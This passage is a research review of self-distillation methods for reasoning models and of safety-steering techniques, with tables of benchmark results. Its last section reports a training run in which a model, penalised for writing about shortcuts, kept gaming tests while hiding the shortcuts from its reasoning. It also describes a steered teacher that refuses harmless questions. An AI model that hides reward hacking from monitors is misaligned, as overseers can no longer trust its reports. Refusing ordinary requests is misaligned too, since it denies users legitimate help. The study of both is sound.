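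*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) uses the same idea to teach a model new skills without erasing old ones. Its method, SDFT, shows the copy an expert demonstration for each training question. The researchers first checked that the demonstration makes the copy a good teacher. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right software tool for 42% of requests unaided and for 100% with the demonstration, and the reasoning was sound in all 50 responses they read. The copy's outputs also stayed closer to the original model's (KL divergence 0.68) than those of a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations (1.26). When the researchers trained one model on three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills with SDFT, but with fine-tuning it lost each skill once training on the next began.

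They show that training of this kind amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward for each token:

$$r_t = \ln\frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_S(y_t)}$$

If the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.5 and the copy gives it 0.1, writing "Wait" earns −1.61.

Unlike OPSD's teacher, SDFT's teacher changes during training. After each update, its weights move a small step towards the student's. According to *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), the slow pace keeps the student's target from changing rapidly.

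### How knowing the answer discourages checking

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) applied OPSD to five reasoning models with thinking turned on during training. They tested each model on the same three competition sets, with 16 answers per problem.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
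| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −6.4 (−9.5 to −3.7) |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −5.7 (−8.8 to −2.7) |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −5.8 (−9.0 to −2.8) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −3.7 (−6.5 to −1.0) |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −0.8 (−2.8 to +1.1) |

They trained each model three times, and all 15 runs ended below the starting accuracy.

The drop in accuracy seems to come from the solution in the teacher's prompt. When Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-1.7B without seeing solutions, the student's accuracy rose to 39.2%. When the same teacher saw them, the student's accuracy fell to 35.0%. Both students wrote at most 4,096 tokens per response in training, so the length limit can't explain the difference. Showing the copy only the final answer did less damage than showing it the full solution. The trained models also matched or beat the originals when a test allowed only 4,000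 to 8,000 tokens, but they fell behind at 32,000 and above, where the originals gained most from extra reasoning.

Kaur and colleagues looked for the cause at "forks", their term for positions where the teacher gives no token a probability above 25%. In Qwen3-4B with thinking on, showing the teacher a full solution cut the median share of positions that were forks from 8.3% to 3.5%. In a related model without long reasoning, the share hardly changed. Words such as "wait" and "maybe" often mark forks, and an informed teacher discourages these words. In one response that ended with a wrong answer, the student wrote "But wait", and the informed teacher gave "wait" less than a hundredth of the probability the student gave it. The informed teacher also discouraged "but" in a response that reached the correct answer.

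An informed teacher doesn't necessarily have this effect. Suppose at some point the student's working is wrong half the time, and the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.9 when the working is wrong and 0.1 when it is right. The student can't tell which case it is in. Forward KL is lowest when the student gives "Wait" the teacher's average probability, 0.5, so the student would keep checking. The average falls too low if the teacher discourages "Wait" in both cases, as it did in these examples.

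The trained models wrote 15,391 tokens per response on average, down from 19,395, and used slightly fewer words that express checking or doubt per 1,000 tokens. Kaur and colleagues do not claim that these changes caused the loss of accuracy.

### Testing whether doubt matters

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much doubt a model expresses when it has more information. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100 problems that it rarely solves and counted how often it used ten words that signal doubt, including "wait", "perhaps" and "check".

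| What the model sees besides the problem | Accuracy | Tokens | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its chain of thought | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer that the model wrote from a full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A full solution with its chain of thought | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses. Training on responses written without help lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 only slightly, from 92.2% to 90.9%. Training on responses written with the full solution in view lowered it to 65.5%. The second set was also six times shorter, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expressions of doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar loss. The accuracy of R1-Distill-7B on AIME 2024 fell from 50%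 to 30% after fine-tuning on traces without expressions of doubt.

In a more direct test, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words during ordinary reinforcement learning, in which no teacher sees a solution. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with self-distillation. They call this causal evidence. The result supports the claim that discouraging doubt contributes to the loss of accuracy, but penalising common words such as "might" and "check" could also harm a model in other ways.

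Their results also help explain why self-distillation works well elsewhere. They used SDPO, a variant by Hübotter and colleagues whose teacher can see an earlier correct answer. SDPO had succeeded on chemistry questions, but there were only six types of question, and the same types appeared in training and testing. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on at most 128 mathematics problems, it quickly learned to solve those problems in responses up to eight times shorter. However, its accuracy fell on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, and it fell further when the model had trained on fewer problems. A model can solve a narrow task it has practised without checking its work much, but it still needs to check its work on unfamiliar problems.

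Updating the teacher to follow the student made the problem worse, even when the updates were slow. As the student became more confident, the teacher became more confident too, and training on its next targets discouraged doubt even more. Asking the teacher to express uncertainty helped only a little. When the teacher could see the full solution, this request raised the count of doubt words from 8.8 to 31.4, still far below the 182.5 without a solution, and most of the loss in accuracy remained.

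### Two vectors for an informed teacher

*Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Steered-Teacher OPSD, a method that changes the teacher's hidden states instead of its prompt. It targets the lack of reconsideration and a second fault, in which students justify a step with phrases like "The example solution uses" even though they have no such solution. Students learn these phrases from a teacher that does have one.

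The method uses one vector for each of the two faults, both computed from 64 problems kept out of training. For the citation vector, the researchers had the informed teacher write solutions and selected the passages that follow a word signalling reconsideration. They subtracted the average hidden state of the passages that don't mention the reference from the average of those that do. They used only these passages because a broader vector might stop the teacher from using the reference at all.

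The reconsideration vector comes from the original model working without a solution. The researchers computed a separate difference of means for sentences that begin with checking ("let me check"), backtracking ("wait") or hedging ("maybe"), each compared with sentences that begin with none of these. They then had to decide how much of each direction to use. Let $g$ list how far the informed teacher's probability for each of the three kinds of word falls short of the original model's. A small push along one direction changes all three probabilities, and these changes form one column of a matrix $M$. The weights $w$ are the non-negative numbers that minimise

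$$\|Mw - g\|^2$$

Suppose there are only two behaviours, checking and backtracking. A push along the checking direction raises the probability of checking by 0.02 and leaves backtracking unchanged, while a push along the backtracking direction raises checking by 0.01 and backtracking by 0.03. If checking falls short by 0.04 and backtracking by 0.06, weights of 1 and 2 on the two directions close both gaps. The reconsideration vector is the weighted sum of the directions, scaled to length 1.

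While the teacher scores the student's text, software changes its hidden state at layer 22 at every position:

$$h' = h - \alpha_{\text{ref}}\, v_{\text{ref}} + \alpha_{\text{recon}}\, v_{\text{recon}}$$

Chen and colleagues steered only the teacher, not the student. To choose the two strengths, they had the steered teacher write some responses and looked for settings where it cited the solution about as rarely as the original model and wrote responses of similar length. For Qwen3-4B, the strengths were 2.29 and 9.50, and the combined steering vector was about 13% as long as a typical hidden state.

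The table shows average percentage accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, then the percentage of responses that cite a solution. Purified OPSD, an earlier remedy by Shen and colleagues, runs the teacher a second time with the solution but without the question. It then subtracts the resulting log-probabilities from the teacher's usual ones.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
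| None | 59.4 / 13.6 | 65.3 / 20.0 | 63.9 / 20.6 |
| Plain OPSD | 52.5 / 66.7 | 58.9 / 63.9 | 60.6 / 32.2 |
| Purified OPSD | 59.4 / 11.9 | 64.2 / 20.3 | 62.5 / 25.3 |
| OPSD, teacher steered with a random vector | 50.0 / 71.4 | 60.0 / 65.8 | 57.5 / 28.9 |
| Steered-Teacher OPSD | 61.1 / 13.1 | 66.1 / 19.2 | 63.3 / 13.3 |

Steering removed almost all the added citations and recovered the lost accuracy. (The untrained models are counted as citing a solution in 14–21% of responses because the word list includes phrases such as "the user said".) A random vector did neither, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. The gain over no training is small, at 6 more correct answers out of 360 for Qwen3-4B.

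The evidence on reconsideration is weaker. Plain OPSD barely changed how often Qwen3-4B's students wrote hesitation words, from 13.7 per 1,000 tokens before training to 13.9 after. The reconsideration vector must still be useful, because using it alone gave better students than plain OPSD. Using the citation vector alone did too, but only the two together raised Qwen3-4B above its original accuracy.

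Chen and colleagues also tried two simpler alternatives on Qwen3-4B. In the first, they prompted the teacher to double-check every step and never mention the example. The resulting students did worse than those trained with plain OPSD, which may be partly because reasoning models are bad at following instructions about their own reasoning. In the second, they steered the original model directly while it solved the test problems, with no training, and its accuracy barely changed.

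### A steered teacher that sees no solution

If showing the teacher the solution causes the trouble, a steering vector could supply the teacher's advantage instead. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, ACSD. The model first makes four attempts at each of 512 problems. Attempts that reach the right answer within a token budget (4,096 or 8,192, depending on the model) form the positive group. All others, including correct attempts that exceeded the budget, form the negative group. The researchers scale every hidden state to length 1, average each group, and subtract the negative average from the positive one to get the steering vector. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model with this vector added at every position, scaled to the length of the hidden state there.

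To choose the layer and strength, they took attempts from the negative group on other problems, cut them off partway and let the steered model finish them. In DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the best setting raised the share of correct endings from 26.6% to 66.0%.

The next table gives average accuracy in percent on the previous three competition sets and AIME 2026, with 12 answers per problem. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. The last column shows the original model with the teacher's vector attached during the test.

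| Model | No training | GRPO | OPSD | ACSD | Direct steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 67.6 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 71.9 | 25.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.4 | 43.1 | 43.3 | 44.0 | 13.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 64.1 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 66.3 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 62.4 |

ACSD has the highest average on every model, though its lead over OPSD on Qwen3-4B is only 0.1 points. More surprisingly, steering R1-0528-Qwen3-8B directly lowers its score by 42 points, yet a copy steered with the same vector is the best teacher in the comparison (last column). Either of two things could explain why a model that can barely solve problems itself still gives useful targets. The teacher only scores text that the unsteered student wrote, so its own mistakes never enter the text and can't compound. The student also moves only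 part of the way towards the teacher in 200 updates with a clipped loss.

The vector seems to reflect finishing in time more than being correct. A vector built only from correct attempts, by subtracting long ones from short ones, also improved the student. A vector built from correct and incorrect attempts of equal length helped at first, but the student's accuracy later fell below its starting point. This fits the finding by Nwadike and colleagues that directions for correctness predict success but don't cause it. Random and reversed vectors made the student worse. Extracting the vector takes little data: one extracted from 64 attempts at 16 problems produced a student that reached 70.8%.

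ACSD also improved R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's coding when the vector came from attempts at programming problems. The share of LiveCodeBench v6 problems the model solved in a single attempt rose from 49.6% to 51.0%. The share it solved at least once in 12 attempts rose from 65.7% to 70.9%, about 9 more of the 175 problems. OPSD reached 66.3% on the 12-attempt measure.

### Why plain OPSD helps in one paper and harms in another

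Chen and colleagues found that plain OPSD lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 59.4% to 52.5%, while Lu and colleagues found that it raised the model's accuracy from 62.3% to 65.2%. Of the other two papers on OPSD, one also reports a drop and the other a gain.

| | Kaur and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change for Qwen3-4B (points) | −5.7 | −6.9 | +0.2 (best checkpoints: +2.4) | +2.9 |
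| Divergence | Jensen–Shannon | Jensen–Shannon | forward KL | forward KL |
| Clipping | none reported | none reported | yes | yes |
| Longest training response (tokens) | 4,096 | 8,192 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00002 | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |
| Test problems × answers to each | 90 × 16 | 90 × 4 | 90 × 12 | 120 × 12 |

Differences in test sets don't explain the conflicting results, because the gain from OPSD in Lu and colleagues' experiment is still 2.6 points without AIME 2026. Response length can't fully explain them either, because Kaur and colleagues used the same length limit and found a loss.

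Chance is an unlikely explanation too. If an experiment uses $n$ problems and $k$ answers to each, the standard error of a change in accuracy is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2 + 2u/k}{n}}$$

Here $s^2$ is how much the true change varies between problems, and $u$ is the average variance of a single answer. The interval that Kaur and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B implies a standard error of 1.6 points, so $s^2$ is about 0.009 if $u$ is about 0.1, which is plausible when a model always or never solves many of the problems. The standard error is then about 2.6 points for the loss in Chen and colleagues, with an approximate interval of −11.9 to −1.9, and about 1.5 points for the gain in Lu and colleagues, with an approximate interval of 0.0 to +5.8. The two results differ by 9.8 points, more than three times the standard error of the difference. By the same estimate, the steered teacher's lead of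 8.6 points over plain OPSD is clear, but its gain of 1.7 points over the untrained model is not.

The choice of checkpoint probably inflates the gains. Zhao and colleagues tested their model every 25 updates and reported the best score on each benchmark alongside the final one. For Qwen3-4B, these best scores average 63.6%, but no single checkpoint averaged more than 62.8%, and the mean over all four checkpoints was 61.6%, barely above the original model's 61.2%. Lu and colleagues selected checkpoints in the same way. In a separate run on R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, their OPSD student beat the original model early on but fell to 67.4% by update 100, just below the original's 67.6%. At other response lengths it never beat the original.

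That could turn a gain into no change, but it can't account for losses of 6 or 7 points. Clipping is a more likely cause. If a teacher gives "Next" and "Wait" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a student gives each 0.5, the unclipped loss pushes "Wait" down. Lu and colleagues cap each term of the loss at 0.06. The term for "Next" is 0.529, so the cap replaces it with a constant that doesn't affect training. The term for "Wait" is −0.161 and falls as the student makes "Wait" more probable, so the clipped loss pushes "Wait" up. The effect will be less tidy with real vocabularies, which are larger, but clipping clearly weakens the pressure against reconsideration wherever teacher and student disagree strongly.

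Thinking mode matters as well. Zhao and colleagues had their student models write with it off. When Kaur and colleagues switched it off during training, Qwen3-4B kept its accuracy, at 59.0% compared with 59.1% before. Chen and colleagues also used a learning rate four times that of the others, which may have added to their loss of accuracy. None of these groups varied these settings one at a time on the same model. So far, the steered teacher's large lead over plain OPSD has been shown only against the unclipped version, and it could shrink if both used clipping.

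## Can a model be made safer without becoming worse at mathematics?

Small models that don't write long chains of thought can learn to refuse more harmful requests with almost no loss on mathematics benchmarks, if they always choose the most probable next token. With random sampling, one such model lost a third of its score on MATH-500. Steering three reasoning models away from unsafe content lowered their average accuracy by about 2 to 9 points.

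### The alignment tax

Safety training often makes a model worse at other tasks, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Training a model to refuse to explain how to poison someone changes weights that the model also uses for algebra, even though the two tasks are unrelated. The 2025 paper *Safety Tax* reported that safety training made reasoning models safer but worse at reasoning.

The size of the tax depends heavily on the method. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, compared several methods on four models that follow instructions but do not reason at length. They measured harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, averaged over seven test sets. Before the training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a harmful compliance of 3.75% and solved 66.3% of GSM8K. The results differed widely:

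- W-DOOR barely changed harmful compliance, but the model now scored 1.4% on GSM8K. Some of this may be a formatting problem, since the scoring required an exact answer format, but the model's coding score also halved.
- BFPO, which mixes general-purpose data into the training, lowered harmful compliance to 2.49% and the GSM8K score to 63.8%.
- Training on an equal mix of helpfulness and safety preferences raised the GSM8K score to 73.2%, but it also raised harmful compliance to 15.76%.

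### A teacher that refuses everything

Li and colleagues' method, SafeSteer, is a form of on-policy self-distillation. The teacher is a copy of the student with a refusal vector added at every token. They computed the vector from the model's hidden states on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions.

The steered copy, used as the teacher, refuses almost any request. When asked who Larry Page is, the steered copy of Llama-3.2-3B replied that it couldn't provide guidance on illegal or harmful activities. On 805 harmless requests, a judge model counted 96.5–100% of each of the four teachers' answers as refusals. This makes the teacher useless as an assistant, but it refuses harmful requests very consistently. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 4.46% of harmful requests when a prompt told it to be safe, and with none when steered.

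The student should learn to refuse without learning to refuse everything. Li and colleagues therefore compare student and teacher on only 50 tokens of the vocabulary, which they select by a vote. The teacher first starts eight answers to each of the 160 harmless instructions, writing up to 7 tokens in the Qwen models and 5 in the Llama models. At each position, every token $v$ in the vocabulary gets a score

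$$\Delta(v) = \ln\frac{q(v)}{p_0(v)}$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability and $p_0$ the original model's. The 200 tokens with the highest scores receive one vote each. After up to 8,960 positions (160 × 8 × 7), the 50 tokens with the most votes become the safety tokens.

Voting keeps extreme scores from dominating because each token counts once, however large its score. If steering raises a token's probability from one in a trillion to one in a million, the token scores 13.8, although the teacher will almost never write it. Raising "sorry" from 1% to 50% scores only 3.9.

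The selected tokens depend on the source and length of the answers. With one token per answer, the vote selects only openings such as "I" and "Sorry". With longer answers, it also selects words that give a reason, such as "illegal" and "harmful". When the researchers used answers from the unsteered Llama-3-8B, most of the selected tokens were formatting tokens such as paragraph breaks. Training on these raised the model's harmful compliance on one test set from 1% to 75%.

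### A loss restricted to 50 tokens

For the training itself, the student writes eight responses to each of 100 harmful requests. At every position, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{v \in S} p(v) \ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p$ is the student's probability and $S$ is the set of safety tokens. This is the reverse KL divergence with all other tokens left out.

Suppose only three tokens could start an answer. The student gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.1, "Sure" 0.6 and "First" 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Minimising the full divergence would move all three probabilities towards the teacher's. If "Sorry" is the only safety token, the loss includes only its term, 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ −0.21. Training then raises the probability of "Sorry" without a target for how "Sure" and "First" share the rest.

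The restriction also makes the target milder. On its own, $p \ln(p/q)$ is smallest at $p = q/e$, about 37% of the teacher's probability, so the student in the example moves towards 0.29 instead of 0.8. Rescaling the 50 probabilities to add up to 1 would remove this limit on their total, but when Li and colleagues tried that, Llama-3.2-3B scored 48.7% on GSM8K, compared with 72.0% for the normal version.

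### Results with and without random sampling

The table shows percentages before and after SafeSteer, with greedy decoding. Average capability covers MMLU, GSM8K, MATH-500, a coding test and a test of general helpfulness.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Average capability | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.87 → 0.91 | 71.68 → 71.39 | 73.1 → 73.5 | 26.6 → 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.59 → 1.48 | 68.90 → 69.17 | 70.4 → 72.7 | 24.8 → 25.2 |
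| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.26 → 4.06 | 63.61 → 62.86 | 72.8 → 72.0 | 37.6 → 36.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.75 → 3.54 | 63.64 → 63.18 | 66.3 → 65.0 | 30.0 → 30.0 |

Both Qwen models became much safer at almost no cost. The Llama models lost slightly more capability and gained less safety.

One model lost more capability under random sampling than under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, Llama-3.2-3B's average capability fell from 60.1 to 55.6, and its MATH-500 score fell from 35.4% to 23.8%. The other three models lost less than a point on average. Greedy decoding can hide damage because it picks a bad token only when that token is the most probable one, whereas random sampling sometimes picks it when it is less probable.

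The MATH-500 scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-4B-Instruct passed 92% of the coding problems but only 26.6% of MATH-500, while Qwen3-8B solved about 98% of ordinary MATH questions in Vitenko's tests, which allowed it to reason at length. The MATH-500 test may have cut off many correct answers or failed to recognise them, in which case its scores might not reflect damage to the reasoning either.

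Restricting the loss to safety tokens preserved accuracy. When Li and colleagues computed the loss over the whole vocabulary, Llama-3.2-3B scored 29.0% on MATH-500 with greedy decoding, 7.8 points below the restricted version. The difference was 2.8 points for Llama-3-8B and less than 2 points for the Qwen models. This comparison covers only capability, so the unrestricted version may also have been safer.

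The students did not pick up their teachers' habit of refusing harmless requests. On the same 805 requests, typical refusal phrases appeared in 1.2–4.0% of the students' answers, compared with 1.4–2.2% for the original models. The largest increase was in Qwen3-4B, from 2.2% to 4.0%, or about 14 more answers. Some of these may not be refusals, since phrases such as "not recommended" also occur in helpful answers. However, the requests were everyday ones, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program, would be a harder test.

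### Unsafe content in the chain of thought

Reasoning models can also produce harmful details in their reasoning even if they then refuse a request. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe how GLM-Z1-9B worked through practical details of poisoning someone's food in its chain of thought before refusing to help. They had two language models rate the reasoning and answers of 15 reasoning models on 20 safety principles, such as privacy and child safety, from 1 (safe) to 5. The reasoning was rated less safe than the answers in every model, but the largest average gap was only 0.03 points because most outputs were harmless.

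To reduce unsafe content in both places, the researchers built a separate steering vector for each principle. They took prompts that had led to an unsafe output and had the same model write a safer version. The vector $v_k$ for principle $k$ is the difference of means between the two sets, pointing from unsafe to safe and scaled to length 1. On a new prompt, the software computes

$$h' = h + \alpha\|h\| \sum_{k=1}^{20} g_k v_k$$

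The gate $g_k$ is 1 if the hidden state is closer to the unsafe average than to the safe one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the state is (3, 4), the unsafe average is (4, 4) and the safe average is (1, 4). The state is 1 unit from the unsafe average and 2 from the safe one, so $g_k$ is 1 and the software pushes the state along (−1, 0), toward the safe average.

In a test of 20 prompts on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, gated steering cut the share of unsafe outputs from 60% to 15%. Applying all 20 vectors to every prompt, without gates, cut it only to 55%.

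The software steers only once, at the end of the prompt and after the last layer. No later layer processes the steered state, so nothing from it enters the attention cache. Steering can therefore directly change only the first token that the model writes, and the rest of the effect has to follow from that token. This is plausible, because Kortukov and colleagues found that a small change in the opening words can greatly change how often a model complies. But a random vector that changed the first token might work too, and the experiments include no such control.

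The next table combines two sets of about 2,000 prompts each, one from sources the researchers had not used to build the vectors. The safety columns show the relative change in the number of unsafe outputs, and the other columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

| Model | Unsafe reasoning | Unsafe answers | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU |
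|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −38% | −18% | +0.7 | −15.2 | −2.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −40% | −44% | +3.6 | −4.0 | −4.9 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | −69% | −38% | −13.3 | −4.4 | −8.2 |

The paper highlights the 7B distilled model, which kept 97.7% of its average accuracy. That average includes losses of 4 to 5 points on two benchmarks, partly offset by a gain on GSM8K. The gain may not reflect better mathematics. If the researchers used the same 2,048-token limit as in their safety tests, a changed opening could have raised the score by making the model finish sooner. MiMo lost too much accuracy on GSM8K for the method to be usable for mathematics in that model. Its MMLU score fell from 29.5% to 21.3%, which is harder to interpret because guessing would give about 25%.

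A model can also appear safer because the quality of its text has declined. When steering continued during the first eight generated tokens, the 7B model's share of unsafe outputs dropped further than with the normal method. But its output had become repetitive or off topic, and the judge rated it safe because it contained nothing harmful.

### Repairing vectors that weaken refusals

Steering a model towards a harmless trait can make it less safe. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that vectors for such traits can weaken refusals, especially if they point partly away from the model's refusal direction. Removing the refusal direction from the vector recovers only part of the lost safety.

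In August 2026, Li and Kasneci proposed searching for a better direction to remove, in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* Their method, CAST, is unrelated to conditional activation steering, which has the same abbreviation. To get the corrected vector, the software removes the original vector's component along a direction $r$ and scales the result back to the original length. For example, if $v = (3, -4)$ and $r = (0, 1)$, removing the component leaves $(3, 0)$, and scaling gives $(5, 0)$.

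An optimiser adjusts $r$ to make refusals of harmful requests as likely as possible, subject to two constraints. The corrected vector must produce nearly the same output as the original on prompts about the target behaviour, and it must not make refusals of harmless requests more likely. If the vector violates a constraint, the weight of that constraint in the loss grows until the vector satisfies it. Like SafeSteer, the method measures refusals using a small set of tokens, such as "cannot" and "sorry".

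The table shows average harmful compliance for vectors that target three behaviours: accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. The rates are high partly because most of the requests included text designed to get around refusals.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
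| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept 88% to 113% of the original effect on the target behaviour, depending on the model. They raised refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous by at most 3.2 percentage points over the unsteered model. Both limits were necessary to keep this increase small. Without them, one vector raised Llama's refusals of these requests by 50 points.

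Li and Kasneci describe the drop in utility as minimal. However, their loss function has no term for accuracy, and the corrected vector is as long as the original, so there is no reason to expect the correction to recover any accuracy the model lost on GSM8K or MMLU with the original vector.

### When the text improves but the behaviour doesn't

A safer-looking chain of thought can also be misleading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The run was small and not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon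 Safety & Security Report* (2026).

During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by these words alone would have wrongly concluded that it had largely stopped taking shortcuts.

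The two measures can differ widely, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the change in its solutions. The unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to 46, while the openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the decline in open discussion.

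When training penalises a model's reasoning, the model can improve its score either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. The second is often easier, because the shortcut is still rewarded. Google cites this run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

What researchers can conclude from a change in the text therefore depends on whether the text is harmful in itself or only a sign of the model's behaviour. A person can read and follow instructions for poisoning someone, so removing them from the chain of thought removes a real harm. The reductions in *Chain of Risk* are useful for this reason, even if the model's inclinations stay the same. A sentence about a shortcut, however, is only a sign of what the model does in its solution. Doubt words are also only a sign of behaviour, and when Vitenko banned them in one model,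 it went on checking its work in Chinese. To find out whether such a behaviour has changed, researchers have to examine the solutions themselves, as Google did.
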